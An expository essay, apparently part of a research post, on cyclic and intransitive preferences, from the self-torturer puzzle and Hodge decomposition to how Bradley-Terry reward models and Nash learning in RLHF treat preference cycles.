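Rubinstein's procedure ignores small differences, but Tversky proved that cycles can arise even when every difference counts. Suppose someone compares two options in each respect, decides how much each difference matters, and adds up the advantages and disadvantages. With three or more respects, their preferences are guaranteed to be transitive only if the importance of each difference is proportional to its size. With two respects, importance need not be proportional to size, but the rule relating them must be the same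 for both, apart from a change of scale.

For example, suppose the worker values extra pay at face value but counts losing d hours of free time at once as a loss of $50 × d²/32. Losing one hour then counts as a loss of only $1.56, which is less than the extra $50 in pay, so the worker prefers the longer week at every step. Losing 40 hours at once counts as a loss of $2,500, which is more than the $2,000 of extra pay, so the worker prefers 40 hours to 80. The worker counts the lost time at every step, but the forty separate losses add up to only $62.50.

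The experiments fit this milder habit better. Ranyard and colleagues compared a model in which the balance between prize and chance shifts gradually with one in which it jumps at a threshold, as it would if people ignored all differences below a certain size. Among the 34 people with majority cycles by the first statistical method, the gradual model fitted better for 23 and the threshold model for two, while neither was clearly better for the other nine. Birnbaum (2010) likewise found that few people's choices fitted any version of Tversky's threshold rule. Rubinstein's three stages are therefore best taken as a simplified account of how cycles arise.

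### Pricing the self-torturer's settings

Voorhoeve and Binmore apply the three stages to a revised version of the self-torturer's puzzle, which they credit to Carlson. In this version, Alice may be able to feel the difference between neighbouring settings, unlike Quinn's self-torturer, but she always finds it slight. At each step she reasons that the pain is about the same and the extra $10,000 is a great benefit, so she turns the dial up. When she compares setting 0 with setting 1,000, she prefers setting 0 because the pain is no longer similar.

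Near the top of the dial, Alice would be comparing sums such as $9,900,000 and $9,910,000, which may also seem similar. She could then no longer ignore only the difference in pain. To fix this, Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest paying her more for the higher steps, so that the sums always look different.

In their view, Alice should treat her preferences between neighbouring settings as an artefact of how the settings are arranged. Neighbouring settings cause similar pain, so she disregards pain at every step, although she cares about it a great deal. She never asks whether $10,000 is worth the additional pain. Her thousand choices are therefore poor evidence that it is, however confidently she made them.

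Telling Alice about the cycle may not help. She might accept that she has made a mistake without knowing where, and still be drawn to the same answers when she sees the same pairs again. Voorhoeve and Binmore therefore suggest that she compare each setting with a distant baseline, such as setting 0, and put a price on the difference. They also suggest jumbling the order of the settings so that she never prices two neighbours in a row.

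They illustrate this with invented figures. Moving from setting 0 to setting 11, where Alice has $110,000 and occasional slight discomfort, is worth as much to her as receiving $60,000 and staying at 0. At setting 749, she has $7,490,000 but is always in great or very great pain, and she would pay up to $50,000 to stay at 0 instead. So setting 11 is better than setting 749, and the best setting is the one for which moving from 0 is worth the most money to her.

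Alice should then repeat the exercise from setting 1,000. Suppose moving to setting 11 would be worth another $2,000,000 to her, and moving to setting 749 another $500,000. These prices are very different from the first ones, but they put the two settings in the same order. She can also check this order by comparing 11 with 749 directly, since they are far enough apart for her to notice the difference in pain.

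If the answers disagree, Alice has to ask which she trusts more and how she reached it. Voorhoeve and Binmore expect her to go back and forth, discarding some judgements and revising others, until the remaining ones agree.

Any list of prices gives a transitive ranking, even if Alice makes the prices up, so the evidence that she has found her real preferences must come from agreement between the results for different baselines. The method is also too coarse to rank neighbours. If her prices could be off by $50,000, she cannot use them to tell whether setting 300 is better than setting 301, although she may learn that both are better than 700. Settings near a baseline must also be compared with a more distant baseline, because Alice might ignore the small difference in pain between them and the nearby one.

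A critic may also object to how Voorhoeve and Binmore choose which answers to check. They leave out any way of presenting the settings that would tempt Alice to rely on similarity, so agreement among the remaining answers cannot show that the excluded ones were wrong. The case against the excluded answers has to rest on how Alice reached them. That case is good if she gave no weight to something she cares about, but weaker if she gave the difference some weight every time, like the worker who counts each lost hour as $1.56.

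### Whether a cycle can be what someone wants

Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, argues that rationality requires transitive preferences only in some cases. Baumann relies on utility functions that are not linear in the differences between options, and treats choice as essentially comparative. Baumann accepts that this can lead to hard choices but denies that it makes rational choice impossible.

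The worker values the lost free time at $62.50 when adding up the steps, but at $2,500 when comparing the two ends directly. A defender of transitivity will say that adding up the steps leaves out most of the loss. Someone who thinks value is comparative can reply that the loss has no fixed value to divide among the steps. On this view, the two totals need not match, because losing 40 hours matters in a way that losing one hour never does.

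This reply works well for some choices. Suppose two people compete for a trophy using Butler and Pogrebna's lotteries. One contestant picks a lottery from a pair, the rival gets the other, and whoever wins the larger prize takes the trophy. A contestant who cares only about the trophy should pick X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. A defender of transitivity can accept this cycle of choices and say that having X against Y is a different option from having X against Z. The contestant's preferences between such contests can then be transitive.

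Alice is harder to defend in this way. The pain at setting 750 is just as bad for her whether she moved there from setting 749 or from setting 0. The worker's case is similar. Someone working 79 hours has little free time left, and losing another hour may hurt far more than losing the first one did. If the worker still values that hour at $1.56, that looks more like an oversight than a considered view.

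To find out which it is, an observer can ask about the same neighbours in a way that makes the small difference hard to ignore, for example by expressing each small increase in Alice's pain as extra days of great pain over her lifetime. If she then refuses some of the higher steps, her earlier answers probably left out something she cares about. If she still accepts them all, neglect is a less likely explanation.

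Voorhoeve and Binmore's two baselines provide another test. By the worker's own rule, the prices of two possible weeks would be:

| Move to | From 40 hours | From 80 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | $300 | $0 |
| 56 hours | $400 | −$300 |

Moving from 40 to 56 hours, for instance, brings $800 in pay and a loss of free time that counts as $400. The worker therefore ranks 56 above 48 when starting from 40 hours, but 48 above 56 when starting from 80. A worker who gave each week a fixed value and merely ignored small differences would rank the two the same way from both baselines.

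If the prices agree from several distant baselines but conflict with the choices between neighbours, those choices were probably errors. If the rankings change with the baseline in a regular way, the worker may really have comparative preferences. But the baseline might have distorted the prices, for example by making its own level of pay seem normal. An observer could reasonably treat the cycle as what the worker wants only if the worker had seen the conflict and given the same answers in later sessions.

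## When local preferences fit one ranking and when they do not

The worker's prices show which of two weeks the worker prefers and how strongly. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, use such strengths to measure how far a set of comparisons is from fitting a single ranking. They represent each option as a point and each comparison as an arrow with a number for its strength. Here, each arrow points towards the preferred option. Following an arrow backwards changes the sign of its number, so if moving from A to B counts as +3, moving from B to A counts as −3.

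Under the worker's rule, an extra hour is worth $50 minus $1.56, so each arrow from one workweek to the one an hour longer has a strength of about $48.44. The direct judgement is an arrow of strength $500 from the 80-hour week back to the 40-hour week.

### Adding up the strengths around a loop

The forty arrows from 40 hours up to 80 add up to $1,937.50, and the arrow back to 40 adds another $500. The worker would then be back at the original week but would seem to have gained $2,437.50, the difference between the worker's two totals for the lost time, $2,500 and $62.50.

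No utility function can produce such a gain. If the strength of each preference is the difference between two utilities, the sum around a loop from A to B to C and back to A is (u(B) − u(A)) + (u(C) − u(B)) + (u(A) − u(C)), which is zero. The terms also cancel in longer loops.

Conversely, suppose that every loop sums to zero. We can give one option a utility of 0 and every other option the total strength along a path of comparisons from the first option to it. Any two paths to the same option give the same total, because going out along one and back along the other makes a loop, which sums to zero. So a utility function that matches all the strengths exists if and only if every loop sums to zero.

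Jiang and colleagues point out that currency markets work the same way. If a trader could change dollars into euros, euros into yen and yen back into dollars, and end up with more dollars, no list of currency values could match all three exchange rates. The rates among seven real currencies did not allow this kind of gain.

The loop condition is stricter than transitivity. Suppose someone prefers B to A by 1, C to B by 1, and C to A by 1. These preferences are transitive, and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 put A, B and C in the right order. But the loop from A to B to C and back to A sums to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so no utilities match all three strengths. A cycle of preferences always violates the condition, because its arrows all point the same way around the loop and their positive strengths cannot sum to zero.

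A chain of local preferences without a direct judgement between its two ends contains no loops, so some utility function always fits it perfectly. The worker's forty local preferences would fit one even if the worker had badly neglected the lost time, so a perfect fit is no evidence for the stepwise conclusion.

### Separating the ranking from the circle

When some loops do not sum to zero, the Hodge decomposition shows how much of the person's preferences a ranking can explain. It splits any set of arrows into a part that comes from a utility function and a part that runs in circles. In the circular part, the total strength of the arrows into each option equals the total strength of those out of it, so this part favors no option overall.

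For example, suppose someone strongly prefers B to A, but slightly prefers C to B and A to C:

| Preference | Strength | Ranking part | Circular part |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| C over B | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| A over C | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The preference strengths around the loop sum to 6. Each option has one arrow in and one arrow out, so the circular part must be the same on all three arrows, or 2 on each. Subtracting it leaves numbers that sum to zero, and these fit utilities of 0 for A, 1 for C and 2 for B. This ranking reverses two of the three preferences, because they are much weaker than the preference for B over A.

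The ranking part is also the least-squares fit, meaning that no other utility function has a smaller total squared error. The sum of squares for the original strengths equals the sum for the ranking part plus the sum for the circular part. Here the total is 16 + 1 + 1 = 18. The ranking part contributes 6 and the circular part 12, so the ranking accounts for a third of the total.

Jiang and colleagues judge how reliable a ranking is by the size of the circular part. When they ranked six films from Netflix viewers' ratings, the circular part made up 30% of the total if they measured strength by how many more viewers preferred one film to the other, and 77% if they used the average difference in stars. The reliability of a ranking can therefore depend heavily on how one measures strength.

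They also stress that the circular part may be a real feature of the preferences rather than error. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) accordingly built a reward model with one component for scores and another for cycles. On a standard test of reward models, it did slightly better than models with only one of these components.

### A long loop that local checks miss

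Some inconsistencies appear in triangles, which are sets of three options where the person has compared every pair. Jiang and colleagues call this part of the circular flow the curl. The rest, the harmonic part, sums to zero around every triangle but not around some longer loop. In their six-option example, every triangle is consistent but the loop through all six options is not.

An extreme case is a chain of at least three steps with a direct judgement between its ends. The direct judgement closes the chain into a single loop through every option. There are no triangles, so a program that checked only triangles would find nothing wrong.

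Even if someone compares every pair, the conflict can look trivial on a standard measure of consistency. The measure takes the number of circular triads (cycles of three options), divides it by the largest number possible, and subtracts the result from 1. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to check language models that decide who should receive housing or emergency care first.

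Suppose someone prefers the longer week in every pair except 80 hours against 40. Each of the 39 weeks in between forms one circular triad with those two. The largest possible number of circular triads for 41 options is 2,870, so the measure is 1 − 39/2,870, or about 0.99. For a similar chain of eleven options, it would be 0.84. The longer chain therefore looks more consistent, although it contains the same kind of conflict.

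Intermediate comparisons divide the long loop into triangles. Suppose the worker uses the same rule to compare 40 hours with 42, 43 and so on. Going from 40 to 41 and then to 42 is worth $96.88, but going straight from 40 to 42 is worth only $93.75, so this triangle sums to about $3.13. The sums grow steadily, up to $121.88 for the triangle of 40, 79 and 80 hours. The 39 triangles add up to $2,437.50, the same as the long loop.

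This illustrates a theorem that Jiang and colleagues apply to rankings. If triangles fill in every loop and each triangle sums to zero, then every loop sums to zero. So when a loop does not sum to zero, an observer who asks for the intermediate comparisons will find an inconsistency in at least one triangle, although here no triangle contains more than 5% of the loop's total.

Jiang and colleagues loosely suggest that when most of the inconsistency is in triangles, a ranking is reliable for options that are far apart but not for close ones. For example, people may disagree on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas but agree that they prefer caviar and truffles to all three. This advice can fail for a chain. If the worker compares all 820 pairs of weeks by the same rule, the inconsistency has no harmonic part, but least squares ranks 75 hours highest and 45 hours lowest, and puts 80 hours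 above 40, contrary to the direct judgement.

### Fitting a ranking to eleven options

A shorter example shows what least squares does when the only comparisons are the steps and the direct judgement. Someone has eleven options, x₀ to x₁₀, and prefers each to the one before it by 1, but prefers x₀ to x₁₀ by 2. The loop sums to 10 + 2 = 12. Least squares divides this equally among the eleven comparisons, so the circular part of each is 12/11, or about 1.09.

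| Preference | Strength | Ranking part | Circular part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each option over the one before (ten steps) | 1 | −0.09 | 1.09 |
| x₀ over x₁₀ | 2 | 0.91 | 1.09 |

The fitted step is (1 − 2)/11, or about −0.09, so the ranking runs from x₀ at the top to x₁₀ at the bottom and reverses all ten local preferences. But the ranking accounts for only 0.91 of the total squared strength of 10 × 1² + 2² = 14, or about 6.5%.

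More generally, if a chain has n steps of strength s and the direct judgement has strength D in the opposite direction, the fitted step is (s − D)/(n + 1). The ranking reverses when the direct judgement is stronger than one step. The number of steps doesn't affect this, because lowering every fitted step by a small amount lowers the fitted difference between the ends by n times that amount. If an observer has only yes-or-no answers and counts each as 1, then s = D, and all eleven options tie.

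Least squares can also give more weight to comparisons the person has made more often. Suppose an observer asks about each pair of neighbours three times and for the direct judgement only once, and always gets the same answers. The fitted step is then 1/13, or about 0.08, and x₁₀ ranks highest. The person's preferences haven't changed, so the reversal comes entirely from how often the observer asked each question.

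A better fit would not show which judgement to trust either. For the worker's forty steps and direct judgement, least squares gives a fitted step of about −$11 and ranks 40 hours highest. This ranking explains 58% of the squared strengths but contradicts all forty local preferences. It fits fairly well because the direct judgement, at $500, is much stronger than any single step.

### Dropping as few comparisons as possible

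Another way to repair inconsistent preferences is to keep as many of them as possible. Jiang and colleagues show that finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons, when all strengths are equal, means finding the smallest set of arrows whose removal breaks every cycle. This problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large set of comparisons. The problem is easy for a chain with one direct judgement, because removing any one arrow breaks the only cycle.

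With eleven options there are eleven such repairs, and each leaves a complete ranking. For example, if we drop the preference for x₄ over x₃, the remaining preferences run x₃ ≻ x₂ ≻ x₁ ≻ x₀ ≻ x₁₀ ≻ x₉ ≻ … ≻ x₄. A few of the results are:

| Dropped preference | Best option | Worst option |
|---|---|---|
| x₀ over x₁₀ | x₁₀ | x₀ |
| x₁ over x₀ | x₀ | x₁ |
| x₄ over x₃ | x₃ | x₄ |
| x₁₀ over x₉ | x₉ | x₁₀ |

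Dropping the direct judgement preserves the stepwise conclusion, but dropping any one of the ten local preferences means rejecting it. Each option comes first in exactly one of the resulting rankings. Dropping a local preference also puts the two neighbours it compares at opposite ends of the ranking, although they differ only slightly.

The blogger niplav calls the number of equally small repairs the "confusion" of a set of preferences. It is 1 for preferences that are already consistent and 11 for this chain. All eleven repairs keep ten preferences, so we cannot choose between them by counting how many each one keeps. Ten of the eleven reject the stepwise conclusion, but that is not an argument against it, since this count also depends on how finely the chain is divided.

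If we use the strengths and remove as little total strength as possible, we keep the direct judgement, because it has a strength of 2 and each step has a strength of 1. But ten repairs still tie, and they don't all result in the same best option.

Keeping as many preferences as possible also does not guarantee that the consistent ones survive. Someone might have consistent preferences among fruits and among dairy products but not among foods in general. Ideally, a repair would leave their ranking of fruits unchanged. niplav shows that both least squares and the smallest repairs can reverse preferences within such a group, though in tests on small sets of options the smallest repairs preserved them more often than least squares did.

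Choosing between repairs therefore requires evidence about how the person reached each judgement, or about which they would rather keep. A reader of an earlier draft by niplav, *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, argues in a comment that people's preferences about their own preferences should help to decide such conflicts, as well as the simplicity of the repair.

### Trade-offs that do not add up to a utility function

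Economists faced the same problem when they studied goods that people can buy in any amount. A consumer's local preferences are the rates at which they would exchange a little of one good for a little of another. The integrability problem is whether a single utility function could account for all these rates. In 1906 the mathematician Vito Volterra pointed out that the economist Vilfredo Pareto had assumed that such a function always exists, even with three or more goods.

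The assumption can fail with just bread, jam and money. Suppose someone values a jar of jam at $1 when they have a loaf of bread and at nothing when they don't, but never minds gaining or losing bread. They start with a loaf and buy a jar of jam for 97 cents. They then give up the bread for one cent, give up the now worthless jam for another cent, and accept a new loaf along with one more cent. Each exchange seems to be an improvement, but they end up with one loaf, as they started, and 94 cents less. Someone with a utility function would have minded losing the bread while they still had the jam.

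In *The “Integrability Problem”*, Border (2016) describes how to recover a utility function from what a consumer buys at every combination of prices and income. The main step is working out how much income would keep the consumer equally well off as prices change. If the consumer buys ten loaves and the price of bread rises by one cent, they need about ten cents more. Adding up these amounts gives the income they need at any prices, but only if the total does not depend on the order in which the prices change. This is the loop condition again, since two routes to the same prices form a loop.

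A consumer without a utility function can go round in circles even if nobody exploits them. Deissenberg (1992), in *Limit cycles in local preference optimization*, considers a consumer who looks for the best affordable combination of goods by always moving in a preferred direction. The search is guaranteed to succeed only if the consumer's preferences are transitive or each move follows the direction of fastest improvement. Otherwise the consumer may be drawn into a limit cycle, a closed path that attracts nearby paths, and never reach the best combination. An AI system that kept making small changes to a plan, each of which its user preferred, could get stuck in the same way.

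### How errors grow with the length of a chain

If the worker's direct judgement is correct, the forty local answers overstate the value of the longer week by $2,437.50 in total, or about $61 each. An error in the same direction at every step is a bias. If each of n answers is too high by the same amount b, their sum is too high by nb, so the total error grows in proportion to the length of the chain.

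Independent random errors add up more slowly because they partly cancel. If each has a typical size of σ, the sum of n errors has a typical size of σ√n. Random errors of about $61 in all 41 of the worker's answers would typically produce a loop sum of √41 × $61, or about $390. The actual loop sum is more than six times as large, so random errors of that size are a poor explanation for it. Asking each question a hundred times and averaging the answers would reduce the typical random error in the loop sum to about $39 but leave the bias at $2,437.50.

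Cutting the chain into half-hours makes both problems worse. If the random error in each answer stays the same size, the loop's typical error rises to about $550 because it now contains 81 answers. The total bias also grows, because each answer is less biased than before but there are twice as many. Under the worker's rule, losing half an hour counts as only $0.39, so all eighty losses add up to $31.25 instead of $62.50, leaving out even more of the $2,500 loss.

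*Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2019) shows how random errors depend on which pairs a person compares. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one option to another depends only on the difference between their scores, and treats each compared pair as a one-unit electrical resistor. When each pair is compared many times, the error in the estimated scores grows with the square root of the resistance of the whole network.

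A chain of forty steps from 40 to 80 hours has a resistance of 40 between its ends. The direct judgement adds a second connection with a resistance of 1, which reduces this to 40/41, or about 0.98. But the resistance between 40 and 60 hours is still about 10, because both routes pass through at least twenty comparisons, so one direct judgement does much less to locate the weeks in the middle.

Comparing every week with a single baseline, as Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest, keeps the resistance between any two weeks at 2 or less, however many weeks there are.

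## How value learning turns pairwise judgements into scores

A system that learns values from people usually has to compute scores from many records of which of two options someone picked. It seldom gets prices like the worker's.

Developers of language models do this on a large scale, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) divides the procedure into three stages. Developers train a language model on examples of good answers, then train a reward model on people's comparisons between answers, and finally train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

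The reward model normally relies on the Bradley-Terry model. If A and B have the scores r(A) and r(B), the chance that a person prefers A to B is

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. To find the scores, developers minimise the Bradley-Terry loss,

L = Σ ln(1 + e^(−(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)))).

The sum runs over all comparisons, y⁺ is the answer the person picked, and y⁻ is the one they rejected. A comparison adds 0.69 to the loss if the two scores are equal, 0.05 if the picked answer leads by 3, and 3.05 if it trails by 3.

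In the last stage, developers reward the language model for high scores but penalise it for departing from its original behaviour. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the ideal result. Ideally, training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. A weaker penalty means a larger β.

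Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. Raheja and Pochhi point out that the best-known method of this kind, direct preference optimisation, still assumes the Bradley-Terry model.

### Eleven options and two ways to sample them

Like any utility function, these scores cannot represent a cycle of preferences, so a Bradley-Terry model has to treat some of the answers in the cycle as noise.

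The model also determines how strong the implied preferences must be. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) gives a formula in which the odds of successive preferences multiply. If 60% of people prefer B to A and 60% prefer C to B, the odds are 1.5 to 1 each time, so the odds for C over A must be 2.25 to 1, or 69%.

Suppose there are eleven options, x₀ to x₁₀. At each step 60% of people prefer the later option, but only 5% prefer x₁₀ to x₀. A model trained only on comparisons between neighbours fits its data perfectly by making each score 0.405 higher than the one before. Over ten steps the odds grow to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model predicts that 98% of people prefer x₁₀ to x₀. Over forty steps, as in the worker's chain, the predicted odds would be about 11 million to 1.

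Asking people to compare x₀ with x₁₀ directly reveals the error, but, as with least squares, the new ranking depends on how often the developers ask:

| Questions per neighbouring pair, for each endpoint question | Fitted step | Predicted share for each option over the one before | Predicted share for x₁₀ over x₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours only | +0.405 | 60% | 98% |
| 1 | −0.147 | 46% | 19% |
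| 5 | +0.013 | 50% | 53% |

The ranking runs from x₀ down to x₁₀ in the second row and is reversed in the third, even though people's preferences are the same in every row.

The reversal occurs because, at the best Bradley-Terry fit, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Halpern and colleagues trace this property to Ernst Zermelo in 1929. Each middle option wins 60% of its comparisons with the option before it and 40% of those with the option after it. The fitted steps on either side of it must therefore be equal, so all ten steps have the same size, d.

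Let w be the number of questions about each neighbouring pair for every endpoint question. Let p be the share who prefer each option to the one before, and q the share who prefer x₁₀ to x₀. Writing σ(t) for 1/(1 + e^(−t)), the condition for x₁₀ is

w·σ(d) + σ(10d) = w·p + q.

If d were zero, the left side would be (w + 1)/2, and it grows as d grows. So d is positive exactly when w·p + q is more than (w + 1)/2, which we can rearrange as

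w(p − ½) > ½ − q.

x₁₀ ranks first if it won more than half of its comparisons. With 100 questions about each pair, it won 60 against x₉ and 5 against x₀, or 65 out of 200. With 500 questions about each neighbouring pair and 100 about the two ends, it won 305 out of 600. The ranking flips when w passes 4.5, however long the chain is.

The model can even contradict a preference that everyone shares. If nobody preferred x₁₀ to x₀, the model would still rank x₁₀ first with six questions per neighbouring pair, because x₁₀ would have 360 wins out of 700. Halpern and colleagues note that Bradley-Terry scores match unanimous preferences when the data cover all pairs and each option has its own freely adjustable score, but here the data leave out most pairs.

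Some developers also replace people's answers with the majority's answer for each pair. In the example, this would change 60% to 100% and 5% to 0%, and lower the threshold from 4.5 to 1. A slight local preference would then have as much weight as an almost unanimous direct judgement.

### Why more answers do not settle it

More data alone does not solve the problem. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when no scores fit the data, Bradley-Terry training finds the closest fit, weighting each pair by how often people compared it. Collecting ten times as many answers in the same proportions leaves these weights unchanged.

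They tested this on artificial data. With 131,072 comparisons that fitted the Bradley-Terry model, the average error in the predicted shares was about 2.8 percentage points. With the same number that did not fit it, the error was 6.6 points, although the learned scores were approaching the same target in both cases.

Pukdee and colleagues also warn that the Bradley-Terry model may be unsuitable when the preferred answer is an edited version of the rejected one, which is how neighbours in a chain are related.

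In a toy experiment, a small neural network learned scores for a list of items from comparisons between them. It recovered the right order even when 10% of the choices were random. When the comparisons among some of the items formed a loop, it still found roughly the right order but gave the looped items similar scores.

When preferences form a loop, giving the options similar scores makes sense if people confuse them because they are about equally good. Similar scores are misleading if the chain ends somewhere very different from where it began. Suppose everyone prefers each option to the one before but prefers x₀ to x₁₀. If the developers asked about these eleven pairs equally often, all the options would get the same score, as they do under least squares. A system using those scores would be indifferent between x₀ and x₁₀, although everyone prefers x₀.

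Training the language model can also magnify a small difference in scores. In the third row of the table, x₁₀ leads x₀ by only 0.13. Training roughly doubles the probability of x₁₀ relative to x₀ when β = 5, and multiplies it by several hundred when β = 50. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that the trained model can change which comparisons people make next. If the model mostly produced x₉ and x₁₀, people would mostly compare those two, and few new comparisons would include x₀.

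### Copies and coarse descriptions

The set of options matters as well as the number of questions. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three options, in which 40% of people rank them abc, 30% rank them cab, and 30% rank them bca. When people compare every pair equally often, a gets the highest Bradley-Terry score. Adding an exact copy of c gives b the highest score instead, because most people prefer b to c and b is now compared with both c and its copy.

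Every option in a chain is nearly identical to its neighbours, so adding more intermediate options to one part of the chain can change the scores elsewhere. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to options with many close neighbours. This requires a measure of closeness, and in the worker's case it is not obvious whether a ten-hour difference near the top of the chain should count as much as one near the bottom.

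Reward models for language models also compute each answer's score from a list of numbers that describes the answer, rather than storing a separate score for each one. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that more detailed descriptions let the model distinguish more options but also expose more preference cycles, which no scores can fit. In the paper's experiments with jokes, sushi and artificial data, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

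Suppose a description were so coarse that it distinguished only the first five options from the last six. The model could no longer represent a cycle, because a cycle needs at least three distinct options. Only two kinds of comparison would cross the boundary, x₅ with x₄ and x₁₀ with x₀. If people made each equally often, the later group would win 32.5% of the time. If they compared x₅ with x₄ five times as often as x₁₀ with x₀, it would win just over half. A coarse description therefore hides the conflict, but which group scores higher depends on the sampling of comparisons as much as before.

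### One person's cycle or a crowd's

The shares of 60% and 5% could arise even if each person had an ordinary utility function, so they don't show that anyone has cyclic preferences. Suppose everyone gains one unit of value at six of the ten steps. At each of the other four, 95% of people lose two units and the remaining 5% lose one. The first group loses two units overall and so prefers x₀ to x₁₀, while the second gains two and prefers x₁₀. If the bad steps differ from person to person so that each step is bad for 40% of people, the pooled answers match the example exactly.

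A single person who answered each question many times could produce the same record by choosing the later neighbour 60% of the time and x₁₀ over x₀ only 5% of the time. The Bradley-Terry loss would be identical, but the crowd needs a fair way to settle a disagreement, whereas the individual needs to find out what they prefer.

More extreme shares can rule out the possibility that everyone is consistent. A consistent person who prefers x₀ to x₁₀ must reject at least one of the ten steps, so if only 5% of people reject each step, at most half of a consistent crowd can prefer x₀ to x₁₀. If 95% did, some people's answers would have to conflict, either because their preferences form a real cycle or because their answers change.

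Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that different populations can produce identical shares for every pair, so developers cannot in general infer from these shares how many people hold each ranking. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons from each person are enough to work out the mix of preferences in a population. To detect a cycle in one person's preferences along a chain, developers would need more comparisons from each person, because the same person must judge every step and also compare the two ends.

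Pooling people's rankings can easily produce cycles. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that with three or more people, at least one cycle quickly becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. The proof assumes that each person's ranking comes from a random process in which any ranking is possible. The cycle could also be anywhere among a great many answers, so it may have little effect on the choice between two particular ones.

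### How often labels and AI judges conflict

Cycles are hard to measure in the data that developers use. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, assembled 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions. Most of them come from a collection of online discussions in which one comment counts as preferred to another if it was posted later but got a higher score. These preferences cannot form a cycle within a discussion, because some comment would need a higher score than itself. The absence of cycles in such data is therefore not evidence about the preferences of the people who voted.

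*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measures a simpler kind of inconsistency, in which one person gives very different scores on similar prompts. In the PRISM dataset, the typical rater's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they had rated. In the PluriHarms dataset, this happened on about a third of pairs for the typical rater. These inconsistencies are large, but they are not necessarily cycles. Someone who gives 60 to an answer today and 80 to a similar one tomorrow may have changed their standard or noticed a difference between the prompts.

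Researchers often use language models instead of people as judges, and the models are easier to test because they can judge every pair. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two older OpenAI models compare answers from three language models at a time. GPT-4-Turbo violated transitivity on 4.0% to 8.5% of the instructions, most often when the three models being compared were similar in quality. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo violated it on 21% to 23%, whether or not the three were similar.

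Part of the cause was that the judges' verdicts changed with the order of the answers. When Xu and colleagues tried both orders and averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions, they found no cycles between whole models. These results show that averaging can remove many small inconsistencies, but they are weak evidence about chains. In a chain, the judgements between neighbours conflict with the judgement between the distant ends, and averaging over more answers of the same kind would not remove that conflict.

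A developer who finds a cycle may simply correct it. The training procedure in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) checks labels against a trusted reward model and, if they form a cycle that contradicts that model, changes them or gives them less weight. This makes sense for careless answers. But the trusted model assigns scores, so it has already ranked x₀ and x₁₀ one way or the other, and the check would treat whichever answers conflict with its scores as errors.

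### Methods that keep the cycle

Other methods learn preferences between pairs without reducing them to scores. Their results for the chain depend on how people compare the remaining pairs. Suppose the share who prefer the later option falls evenly with the distance between the options, from 60% for neighbours to 5% for the two ends. A majority then prefers the later option only when it is one or two places after the earlier one.

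A Bradley-Terry model trained equally on all 55 pairs would put x₀ first and x₁₀ last. Halpern and colleagues explain that with such data the model ranks options by their average win rate, as does the Borda count, a voting rule. Here x₀ wins 67.5% of its comparisons and x₁₀ wins 32.5%.

Nash learning from human feedback trains a program to predict which of two answers people prefer, then has two language models compete to give the preferred one. Training aims for an equilibrium, a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats more than half the time. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time.

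Each option in the chain loses to the next, and the last, x₁₀, loses to x₀, so no single option can be the equilibrium. Without a penalty for departing from the original model, the equilibrium assigns probabilities of about 24% each to x₀, x₂ and x₄, about 14% each to x₁ and x₃, and zero to the last six options.

That keeps the person away from x₁₀, but it would be odd advice for an individual. A worker asking how many hours to work would get a random answer from the short end of the chain, and nothing about their values explains why x₂ should come up more often than x₁. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, also criticise Nash learning as pessimistic, because it optimises against the worst possible opponent.

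When comparisons come from many people, a mixture of answers can at least reflect their disagreement. Halpern and colleagues report that, in the worst case, Nash learning loses the least average welfare of any method that uses only anonymous comparisons. This guarantee assumes that each person's answers fit a Bradley-Terry model, so it does not cover cycles in one person's preferences. The mixture also need not match the share of people who prefer each answer. As Kim and colleagues point out, if 51% of people prefer one of two answers, Nash learning always gives that answer. Liu and colleagues prove that it mixes answers only when no answer beats all the others by a majority.

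The reward model that Huang and colleagues built, with its separate parts for scores and cycles, predicts the preference for A over B from

r(A) − r(B) + c(A, B),

where c is the cyclic part and c(B, A) = −c(A, B). Huang and colleagues show that an earlier model with only a cyclic part cannot always represent an answer that beats every member of a cycle, which a high enough score can do.

If the data contained only the ten steps and the direct judgement, weighted equally, we could make each score 0.23 lower than the one before and let c add 0.64 in favour of each next option around the loop. The model would then predict both the 60% and the 5% correctly. A system that follows only the scores chooses x₀ and ignores the cyclic part. If it instead uses the full preferences, as Huang and colleagues do when training a language model towards a Nash equilibrium, it may end up with a mixture again.

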